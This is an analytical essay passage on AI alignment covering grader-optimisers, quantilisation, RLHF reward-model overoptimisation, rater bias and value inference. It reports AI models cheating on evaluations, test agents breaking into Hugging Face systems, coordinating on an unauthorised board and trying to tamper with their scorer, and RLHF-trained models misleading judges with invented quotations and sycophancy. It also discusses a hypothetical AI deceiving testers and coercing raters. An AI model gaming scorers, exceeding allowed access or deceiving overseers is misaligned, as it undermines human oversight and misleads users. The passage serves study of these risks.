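Shah agreed that a machine with good values would be safe from the problem Turner described, but he asked how anyone would train one. The mother might instead get an "almost-value-child", who values challenges that require hard work. He would sign up for harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. A programmer training a machine to make diamonds might reward it for putting a picture of diamonds in front of its camera because she thought the diamonds were real, and so teach it to value pictures. Or she might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks,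 and find years later that it was covering the world in quartz.

Shah argued that to avoid such mistakes, the programmer has to judge the machine's plans accurately while she trains it. If she can do that, she already has the sound evaluator that a grader-optimiser would need. In his view, instilling the right values and building a sound evaluator are both difficult because it is hard to tell whether a machine's plans are good.

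Another researcher defended Turner by arguing that fewer things have to go right for a value-child. It only has to care about the right thing, whereas a grader-optimiser is safe only if it cares about the evaluator's score and the evaluator has no flaw it can exploit. People have trained a simulated agent to do a backflip by giving it feedback on its attempts, without writing down an exact definition of a backflip. Once the agent has learned what they want, their feedback doesn't have to withstand every trick a cleverer agent might invent.

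Shah agreed that this was a reason to prefer the value-child but didn't think it settled the matter. He argued that the two dangers may not be equally likely, and that whatever helped a programmer avoid one would probably help her avoid the other. He also thought that an evaluator needn't be perfect, as long as the agent it judges can't find its errors. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent as intelligent as the ones it has to judge. In the end, Turner's defender and Shah both accepted that the better approach wasn't obvious, though the defender still thought the value-child more promising.

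The defender has the better case if the programmer can train the machine while it is still weak and its values then don't change as it becomes more capable. She would have to judge only simple plans, and she could correct the machine before it was able to deceive her. If its values are likely to change as it learns, she has to keep checking them, and the advantage mostly disappears.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) supports part of Turner's argument. It considers AI systems that use other AI systems as helpers, for example to judge their work. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if it learns to maximise the helper's output than if its goal has little to do with that output. The risk also rises with the main system's ability. But a developer who uses an evaluator to train a model creates the dangerous situation, at least during training,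 even if she hopes to produce a value-child.

### Putting limits on the search

A developer who can't tell which kind of mind she has produced can still limit how hard it searches. Turner sketches a planner that starts with a plan to do nothing and thinks of five possible changes. It adopts the first one it expects to lead to more diamonds, then repeats the process until it can't find an improvement. It never considers every possible plan, but it still selects for a high score in each round, and after a hundred rounds it may have examined 500 changes. Shah noted that considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself either, because an earlier search may have produced them.

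Another limit is to accept the first option that scores above some threshold. This works badly if the threshold is high. In the example of the one-in-a-thousand flaw, about 6% of the options that score above 3 have the flaw, compared with about 99% of those that score above 6.

Jessica Taylor, also an AI alignment researcher, proposed a method called quantilisation. The agent starts with a collection of options that are fairly safe on average, such as things a careful person might do. It ranks them by score and then picks at random from the top share, q, instead of taking the very best. If q is 10%, the agent picks from a tenth of the collection, so it is at most ten times as likely to choose any particular option as it would be if it picked from the whole collection at random. The average harm can therefore rise at most tenfold:

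average harm of the agent's choice ≤ average harm across the collection / q

Suppose one option in a thousand has the flaw, and each flawed option now does 100 points of harm. The average harm across the collection is then 0.1 points. The table shows the results for different values of q, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Share the agent picks from | Chance of a flawed option | Average worth before harm | Average harm | Net result |
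|---|---|---|---|---|
| All options | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Top 50% | 0.2% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Top 25% | 0.4% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 1.7 | 10 | −8.3 |

An agent that always took the highest-scoring option from a very large collection would almost certainly lose about 100 points. One that picked at random from the top quarter would gain half a point on average. The harm is as large as the formula allows, because the flawed options always get the highest scores. The developer needs only a reliable upper limit on the average harm across the collection, and doesn't need to know what the flaw is or how many points it adds.

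That limit may be hard to find. If the flaw were ten times as common, picking from the top quarter would lose about 3 points on average. Turner also asked where the collection should come from. If it were drawn at random from all possible plans, even the top share might be mostly plans that nobody wants. A collection of things people already do is safer, but it won't contain many of the new ideas that make a powerful AI useful. The risk also adds up over repeated choices. With q at 10%, the agent has a 1% chance of picking a flawed option each time, and a 63% chance of picking at least one in 100 choices.

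### What trained systems do with a scorer

Developers train AI models partly by scoring their work, and testers then score the models again. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in June 2026 that this can make a model's ability very hard to measure. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids.

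| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

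These results show that GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to pass by forbidden means, but they don't establish that a high score was its goal. METR says the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. It also designed the tests to measure what the model could do, not what it was trying to achieve. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

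An investigation published in August addresses motive more directly. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, learned about the agents during six days at OpenAI. They focused on one week of activity. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 joined the attack.

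The investigators read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted the answers to particular tasks, or access to shared resources. According to Greenblatt, the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. They put great effort into making their cheating look legitimate because they mistakenly thought the automatic scorer would otherwise fail them.

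The agents closely resemble the evaluation-child, who works from a model of his mother. They worked from a picture of the scorer, though theirs was wrong. An agent that cared only about its score would behave this way, but so would one that wanted to complete its task, believed it couldn't do so honestly, and saw the scorer as an obstacle. Greenblatt reports that the agent that started the message board had concluded its task had no legitimate solution. A third possibility is that training had given the agents a habit of getting past tests, without any single goal behind it. Such a habit would be close to what Turner means by a value.

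The agents' written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not reveal everything that influenced them. OpenAI investigated only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, so it could not establish how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has called for AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious incidents of this kind, and how those motives arise from training and deployment.

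The incident also doesn't refute Turner's claim that reflective agents protect their own judgement, because the agents were trying to fool someone else's evaluator. A student who cheats in an exam likewise deceives the examiner but not himself. The findings better support Shah's objection, because OpenAI presumably wanted agents that solved the tasks within the rules, and its training didn't reliably produce them.

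A more direct test would make an agent choose between a correct solution it expects the scorer to reject and a wrong one it expects the scorer to accept. An agent that cares about the work should choose the correct solution, and a grader-optimiser should choose the wrong one. But an agent that realised it was being tested might choose whatever it thought the testers wanted. This is a real concern because METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation.

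METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice tendencies that were more dangerous. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it.

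## What AI systems learn from faulty human evaluations

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to satisfy an automatic scorer. But no program can reliably check most of what people ask of a chatbot, such as advice or a tactful letter, so developers rely on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and the chatbot learns to write the kind they choose. It can also learn their mistakes.

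### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts with a language model that can already write fluent answers. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these comparisons and uses them to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

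If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A 1-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a 3-point lead gives it a 95% chance.

Suppose Leo asks a chatbot whether he should leave university to study the piano. One answer is frank and points out that he hasn't looked into what pianists earn. The other calls him brave and tells him to follow his dream. A half-trained reward model scores the frank answer 1.2 and the flattering one 0.7, so it predicts a 62% chance that a rater will prefer the frank answer. The rater picks the flattering one. Training then raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, each by

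step size × (1 − predicted chance of the winner)

The reward model gave the flattering answer only a 38% chance of winning, so with a step size of 0.5 each score moves by 0.31. The flattering answer's score rises to 1.01 and the frank one's falls to 0.89, which gives the flattering answer a 53% chance of winning next time. As with the brain's prediction errors, a surprising result changes the scores more than an expected one.

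A real reward model calculates each answer's score from its text instead of storing a list of scores, so it can score answers that nobody has rated. The calculation uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and adjusting them to fit one comparison also shifts the scores of similar answers. If 70% of raters prefer flattery in cases like Leo's, the scores that fit best will put flattery about 0.85 points ahead, because a lead of that size implies a 70% chance that a rater prefers it.

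Finally, the developer trains the chatbot, which researchers call the policy. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A simpler method, called best-of-n, skips this training. The chatbot writes n answers to each question, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and how the reward model scores it. Collecting more human comparisons can correct a reward model whose scores don't match what raters prefer, but it can't correct a mistake that most raters make about whether an answer is correct.

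### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that an AI that perfectly learned what earns people's approval, and perfectly maximised it, would kill them. In a passage quoted in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, he says that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A program that predicts ratings as accurately as possible must therefore predict the errors too, so it will give high scores to things that raters would wrongly approve of.

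One reply is that neural networks can learn from data that is mostly mislabelled. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11 labels in 101 were correct, barely more than chance, but the best network still recognised over 90% of new digits. They also tried errors that favoured particular wrong digits. With 20 bad labels for each good one, the network did well unless the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one.

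Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, with enough data, certain networks can become as accurate as any classifier could be despite random errors in their training labels. Just under 90% of the labels can be wrong when there are ten categories, and just under half when there are two, as in a comparison between two answers.

These results depend on the errors being scattered. Suppose many people judge the same 100 pairs of answers, and each gets 40 wrong. A majority vote will correct most of the errors if each person's errors fall on different pairs at random, but none if everyone gets the same 40 pairs wrong.

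| Raters per pair | Majority wrong, random errors | Majority wrong, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 11 | 25% | 40% |
| 101 | 2% | 40% |
| 1,001 | Less than one in a billion | 40% |

In the digit experiments, the chance of a wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the particular image. If people had labelled every untidy 7 as a 1, the network would have learned to read untidy 7s as 1s, and more labels would have reinforced the mistake. The reply therefore shows that carelessness and disagreement among raters are fairly minor problems, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's claim, which is about errors that raters share.

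*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested reward models using a large reward model in place of human raters, with its choices made partly random according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The randomness changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, yet extra comparisons still improved the results in much the same pattern. This is reassuring, but the test was milder than that percentage suggests. Under the formula, an answer beats one that is 3 points better only 5% of the time, so most of the changed labels must have involved pairs of similar quality.

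Errors that raters share can do damage even when the raters are usually right. Suppose they choose the better answer in 95% of ordinary comparisons, but in only 30% of those where the worse answer is confidently wrong. If 5% of the comparisons are of the second kind, the raters are right about 92% of the time overall. A reward model trained on their choices will still tend to score confident mistakes above correct answers. A chatbot trained to score well will then make more confident mistakes than the original data contained, because training favors whatever scores well, even if it was rare in the data.

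### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model's errors are easier to measure when no people are involved. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, researchers at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard for good answers. They had it pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. Because the large model set the standard, its labels were correct by definition, and any gap between its scores and a smaller model's was the smaller model's error.

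The researchers then selected answers that scored well on a small reward model and checked them with the large one. At first both scores rose. With more selection, the small model's score kept rising while the true score fell. For best-of-n, the true score followed a simple curve:

true score = d × (a − b × d)

d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the chatbot's usual ones. The number a reflects how quickly selection helps at first, and b reflects how quickly it starts to do harm. With invented values of 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b, the curve gives these results:

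| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.53 |

The researchers chose the form of the curve using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000. In the example, a developer who kept increasing n would lose about a third of the benefit, but the answers would still be better than the chatbot's unselected ones. Training the chatbot instead of selecting among its answers gave a similar rise and fall.

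Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping the training early. The researchers expected a larger chatbot to exploit the reward model more, but one with 6 billion parameters did so no more than one with 1.2 billion. They tried only those two sizes, both tiny by current standards, and warned that the pattern might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate a reward model.

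Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these chatbots also over-optimise, and that nearly the same curve describes how often GPT-4 preferred their answers. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the greatest possible improvement grows roughly with

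√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. If K is much larger than log M, the developer is optimising harder than the data can justify. Progress from extra data is also very slow. If improvement were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling what 1,000 comparisons achieved would take a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak quality. An ordinary logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. But as in the OpenAI experiments, a reward model supplied the correct answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges that this leaves out a second problem, the difference between the labels and what people really want. One of its examples is a robotic hand that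 learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

### What raters miss

Raters share at least one weakness: they trust a confident tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to give answers an overall mark and another to look for ten specific faults. Refusing to answer a reasonable request lowered the overall mark most. Factual errors lowered it much less, probably because they take more effort to find.

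The researchers then secretly told the chatbots to answer either assertively or cautiously. They checked 300 examples for each kind of fault themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

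Overall marks had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed. This doesn't prove that an assertive tone raises marks, because good answers may also sound more assertive. The crowdworkers' judgement of one fault also affected their judgement of others. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different question, they tended to mark it as factually wrong as well as irrelevant.

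Hosking and colleagues found a hint that training passes this weakness on. Llama 2 13B, a chatbot that Meta trained on many human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received the same marks. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Wen and colleagues tested the effect of training directly. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct. They trained the models to score well, then asked people to judge 250 outputs from before the training and 250 from after it, without saying which were which. The judges earned more if they were right.

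| Task and source of the score | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Rise in wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 points |

Training made the outputs hardly any more accurate, but people approved of them more often. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. After training, the reading models selected evidence that looked helpful, invented quotations, and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tended to try.

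These results point to rater error and not just to faults in the reward model. If the models had learned tricks that worked only on the reward model, people's approval wouldn't have risen. The programming score came from a fixed rule instead of a learned model. A program scored well if it passed the two easiest tests, because the researchers had noticed that people checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The score's correlation with people's judgements was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgements.

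The judges had only three minutes for a passage of nearly 4,000 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. They had ten minutes for each program. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. A developer who pays experts to take their time should get better ratings, but even an expert may have trouble checking a long argument or a large program from a much more capable model.

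One method almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models in this study. Wen and colleagues conclude that a detector can catch deception planted by researchers and still miss deception that ordinary training produces.

### Biases in current reward models

In 2026, two groups looked for faults in reward models that score near the top of public rankings. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested four such models and an older one, DeBERTa. For each model, they chose questions where it gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a right or wrong suggestion from the user. A good reward model should still score the correct answer highest, whatever the user suggests.

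| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | Almost 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Even the best evaluators agreed with about a quarter of the wrong suggestions. A chatbot trained on their scores would learn that contradicting a mistaken user sometimes lowers its score. This encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they like to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

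All five reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. They usually scored a plainly stated wrong answer above the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began with those words, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. One would expect this if they had learned from raters like Hosking's crowdworkers, who trusted assertive answers too much.

Other faults probably didn't come from raters. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had one AI model suggest features that a reward model might wrongly favour, and had others rewrite answers to add or remove each feature. They tested the model listed above as Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major public ranking at the time. It often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words instead of one. Few people are likely to have told a developer they preferred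 the extra spaces, so this error most likely arose in the reward model itself.

When users asked about events that had never happened, the same reward model scored answers with plausible false details an average of 2.52 points higher than answers without them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap amounts to a prediction that people would prefer the invented version about 93% of the time. An AI judge, standing in for people, chose it only 16% of the time. The reward model may have learned this error from raters who never checked the facts, or it may have been unable to distinguish true details from false ones. The researchers confirmed ten of the 17 possible biases that reached the final test, but they relied on the AI judge to decide what people would dislike.

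A developer can also introduce a bias while trying to remove one. Older reward models tended to favour long answers, so the developers of newer ones selected training data to prevent this. Fein and colleagues found that several of the newer models penalise length, and sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

The researchers reduced some of these biases by finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanied a feature such as hedging, and removing it before the reward model calculated its score. This worked for length, hedging and the order of options. It failed for sycophancy, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other harm. A reward model may not represent whether a claim is true separately from whether the user said it.

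Reward models don't copy every rater's mistake. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small reward model trained on 160,800 human comparisons. After training, the model still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of them. GPT-4 Turbo, which had no part in that training, agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with it both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with it both times.

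The raters may have been careless in many of the disputed pairs, and the reward model may have learned from the rest of the data that their choices were odd. The label-noise experiments predict this kind of averaging. But two AI systems can share a misunderstanding, so their agreement doesn't prove that the people were wrong. Some disagreements with human labels are the reward model's errors, but counting all of them as errors would exaggerate how often it is wrong.

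### Flattery in use

Rater error can reach the public quickly, as it did in April 2025 when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users' bad ideas and agreed with almost anything they said, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

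The users' ratings were probably accurate reports of what they liked at that moment. If Leo asks about his plan to study the piano and gives the flattering answer a thumbs-up, he is giving an honest foresight evaluation of advice whose results he hasn't seen. His hindsight evaluation might be much lower, but by the time he could give it, he has closed the conversation and nobody will ask for it. Social media companies have the same problem when they rank posts by engagement.

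Myra Cheng and colleagues tested this weakness in experiments on advice about personal conflicts. People rated flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again, but the flattery also made them more certain they were right and less willing to make peace with the other person. They judged the advice partly by how it made them feel about themselves, so training a chatbot on their ratings would make it more flattering.

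Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. In January 2026, it published a study of conversations in which its Claude models might have distorted users' beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a baseless suspicion or telling someone what to do about a relationship. Severe cases were rare, but users tended to rate these potentially harmful conversations more highly than others. A developer can't solve this by collecting more of these ratings, because the ratings themselves are flawed.

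### How large the harm has been

RLHF has made chatbots much better at doing what people ask, and even in experiments on over-optimisation, performance improved greatly before it declined. The harm from faulty ratings offsets some of this benefit, but nobody has measured the net effect.

Some biases seem to do little harm. When Fein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to school maths problems, removing the length bias raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. They tested only reward models, not the chatbots that developers train with them. A reward model's higher scores for triple spaces don't show that any chatbot has learned to use them, and a developer would notice if one did.

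Errors that people can't see are more serious. In the first reading test by Wen and colleagues, judges accepted 41% of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65% afterwards. The effect on users could be smaller, since they can take longer than the judges' three minutes, or larger, since many don't check at all.

Rare failures can also affect many people when a chatbot is popular. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 seriously misleads someone. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 misleading conversations a day, and most of the people misled might rate them highly. This estimate doesn't measure how many people acted on what they were told, or how many would have found the same encouragement from a friend or a website.

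### Whether rater error could be lethal

Yudkowsky's claim is about a far more powerful AI, so moderate harm from current chatbots doesn't refute it. The two people talking in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* disagree about how biased ratings would lead to a catastrophe. One asks why a slightly wrong reward model would kill anybody. The other agrees that it wouldn't if it were only slightly wrong everywhere, but thinks that human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations and that a powerful AI would find those situations.

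The first speaker suggests that a trillion examples of happy people might be enough to teach an AI a good concept of happiness. The other replies that the AI could learn the concept and still not pursue it. Whenever the ratings and people's happiness differ during training, the AI gets more reward by pursuing ratings, so training favours an AI that wants high ratings. Once it was powerful enough, such an AI, called a grader-optimiser, might lock the raters into mechanical suits that pressed the thumbs-up button for them.

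Raters would give that plan a terrible rating, but training on such ratings might not teach the AI to avoid it outside tests. An AI that understood its situation could learn that the real raters would mark it down for putting simulated people into the suits during a test, but could no longer mark anything down once they were in the suits themselves. An AI whose only goal was high ratings would therefore behave well in the test and badly outside it, without any change in that goal.

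The first speaker's best reply is that early in training, an AI can't yet model the raters in detail, so it may learn simpler aversions, such as not wanting to hurt people. If these last, they could stop it from attacking the raters later, even when the attack would raise its ratings. For this to work, the AI has to generalise from "stabbing people is bad" and "freezing people is bad" to something like "violating people's bodies is bad". But it mustn't go on to conclude that these acts were bad only because raters marked them down.

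The evidence is stronger for the first half of Yudkowsky's claim than for the second. Reward models learn some of the mistakes that raters share, and training can make a chatbot better at exploiting those mistakes. Whether a much more capable AI would come to care about the ratings above everything else depends on how it generalises from its training. Errors in the ratings alone don't determine that.

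## Recovering endorsed values from faulty evaluations

A developer can't correct a mistake that her raters share by collecting more of their ratings. She could instead try to work out which ratings were mistakes and what the raters really value. To do that, she has to separate the effects of people's values on their behaviour from the effects of their errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate them.

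### The chess player who always loses

Suppose a woman plays chess every week and nearly always loses. Her friends think she wants to win but plays badly. Someone who knew only her moves could equally conclude that she wants to lose and is very good at losing.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a goal plus a planner. The planner turns the goal into actions and contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the actions, and many combinations of goal and planner produce the same actions.

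| What she wants | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Badly |
| To lose | Well |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that no goal affects |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Perfectly |

All four explanations predict every move. In fact any goal at all fits her behaviour if the planner ignores it.

Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation. If she sighs after a defeat, she may be sorry to have lost, or she may want people to see her sigh. The error could also do her serious harm if someone acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an observer does on her behalf, some goal that fits all her behaviour would make his choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

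### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. One way to measure a theory's complexity is by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all the woman's moves has 10,000 lines. No explanation that predicts all her moves can be much shorter, because it could itself be run as a program to reproduce them. The explanation "she wants nothing and plays like this" needs those 10,000 lines and perhaps one more, so it is among the simplest.

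Her friends' explanation has to reproduce the same moves and also identify which were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes it longer, because known biases are complex. For example, people will pay more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant large number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of a shopper would have to give the size of the effect for each product. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument, so the explanation would have to specify which judgments to use.

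Preferring simple explanations would fail even if the conjecture were false. Anyone can take the friends' explanation, replace "win" with "lose", and add a line that makes the planner aim for the opposite of its goal. The new explanation predicts the same moves and is hardly any longer. So the friends can't use length to determine whether she wants to win, which is the main thing they hoped to learn. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

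### The assumption already in the formula

If we assume that people usually choose what they expect to bring them closer to what they want, we can conclude that the woman doesn't want to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of claim a normative assumption, and argue that nobody can derive it from observation alone. People often agree about what a third person wants, so they must share some of these assumptions.

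Developers who train reward models already make one. They often write the formula for human comparisons with an extra number, β, called the rationality parameter:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

People pick A over B 88% of the time if β is 1 and A scores 2 points more than B, or if β is −1 and A scores 2 points less. Developers assume β is positive, which means that raters tend to pick what they value. This assumption is sensible, but no set of comparisons could confirm it. Developers also usually give β the same value for every comparison, which is harder to defend because it treats a rater as equally reliable on every question.

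Evidence from inside a person's head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and decides to match Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Someone who could read the program in her head could see whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But brains have no labels, and even if part of the program were labelled "chance of winning", he would have to know that the label was correct. The researchers who recorded the monkeys' neurons faced the same difficulty. They inferred how much a monkey valued each juice from its choices, which assumes that monkeys choose what they value.

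### Twenty ruined dinners

Choices can also hide a particular bias from someone who is looking for it. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, analyse people who learn by trial and error but misperceive some of the results. Suppose a man cooks every evening from one of two recipe websites. Recipes from one site work 60% of the time, and recipes from the other work 30% of the time. He recognises 90% of the good dinners as good, but he also thinks half of the bad ones are good. The share of dinners he believes went well is therefore

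0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% for the better site

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 62% for the worse one

A man with perfect judgement would choose in exactly the same pattern if the sites really succeeded 74% and 62% of the time. An observer who sees which site the man uses, but never sees the dinners, can only guess whether he is biased.

Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can succeed by interfering when watching alone fails, at least for confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. Suppose the man expects 90% of a site's recipes to work, as if he had seen nine successes and one failure. The observer then makes the next 20 fail. If the man is unbiased, he has now seen nine successes in 30 and expects 30% to work, so he switches to a rival site whose recipes he expects to work half the time. If he is so biased that he remembers every new failure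 as a success, he counts 29 successes in 30 and stays.

This test doesn't detect every bias. If the man sometimes overlooks a good dinner but never mistakes a bad one for good, he notices all 20 failures, just as an unbiased man would. The test also assumes that he wants good dinners. If he uses the site because his sister runs it, he will stay through all 20 failures and the observer will wrongly call him biased. Interfering gives the observer better data, but she still needs a normative assumption to interpret it, and each of the proposals for correcting human feedback adds one.

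### What the rater thought she saw

A rater can have excellent values and still approve of a bad answer because she believes something false about it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to model what raters believe. They assume that a rating correctly reflects the rater's values, applied to the answer she thinks she saw. In a simple version,

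rating = sum over features of (value of the feature × her confidence that the answer has it)

One of their examples is a program with a security hole that the rater doesn't notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values a working program at 5 points and a security hole at minus 20. She gives minus 15 to a working program with a hole she has spotted, and 5 to one with a hole she has missed. If she spots half the holes, a developer who knows which programs have holes, but not which holes she noticed, sees an average rating of minus 5 for those programs and concludes that she values a hole at minus 10. The better an AI hides its flaws, the less harmful they will seem to him. If she misses nine holes in ten, for example, he will conclude that she values a hole at only minus 2.

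A developer who knew what she believed would count the program with the missed hole as one without holes. He would then recover the full minus 20, and the AI could learn to avoid holes that she would never catch. But if she never recognised any hole, her ratings would contain no information about how much she minds them.

Lang and Forré suggest adapting a language model to imitate a rater's understanding, then reading her likely beliefs from the model's internal activity. They offer a theory and a plan but no experiment. The plan could go wrong because almost any rating can be explained away by assuming the rater believed something false. If she marks down a flattering answer, a developer using a faulty model might conclude that she misread it and would otherwise have liked it. Without a check on the model of her beliefs, the developer is trusting that model instead of the rater. The method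 reduces the gap between ratings and values if someone can check the model, for instance by planting flaws and asking her which ones she noticed.

Raters can also be wrong about what an AI is capable of. Suppose a rater compares two unfinished drives by a self-driving car, one heading for a narrow mountain road and the other for a motorway. The mountain road is worth 10 points if the car gets through and nothing if it doesn't, while the motorway is worth 7 points for certain. She should prefer the mountain road only if the car has more than a 70% chance of getting through. If she assumes the car drives perfectly, she will prefer the mountain road and train the car to take it even if it can't handle it.

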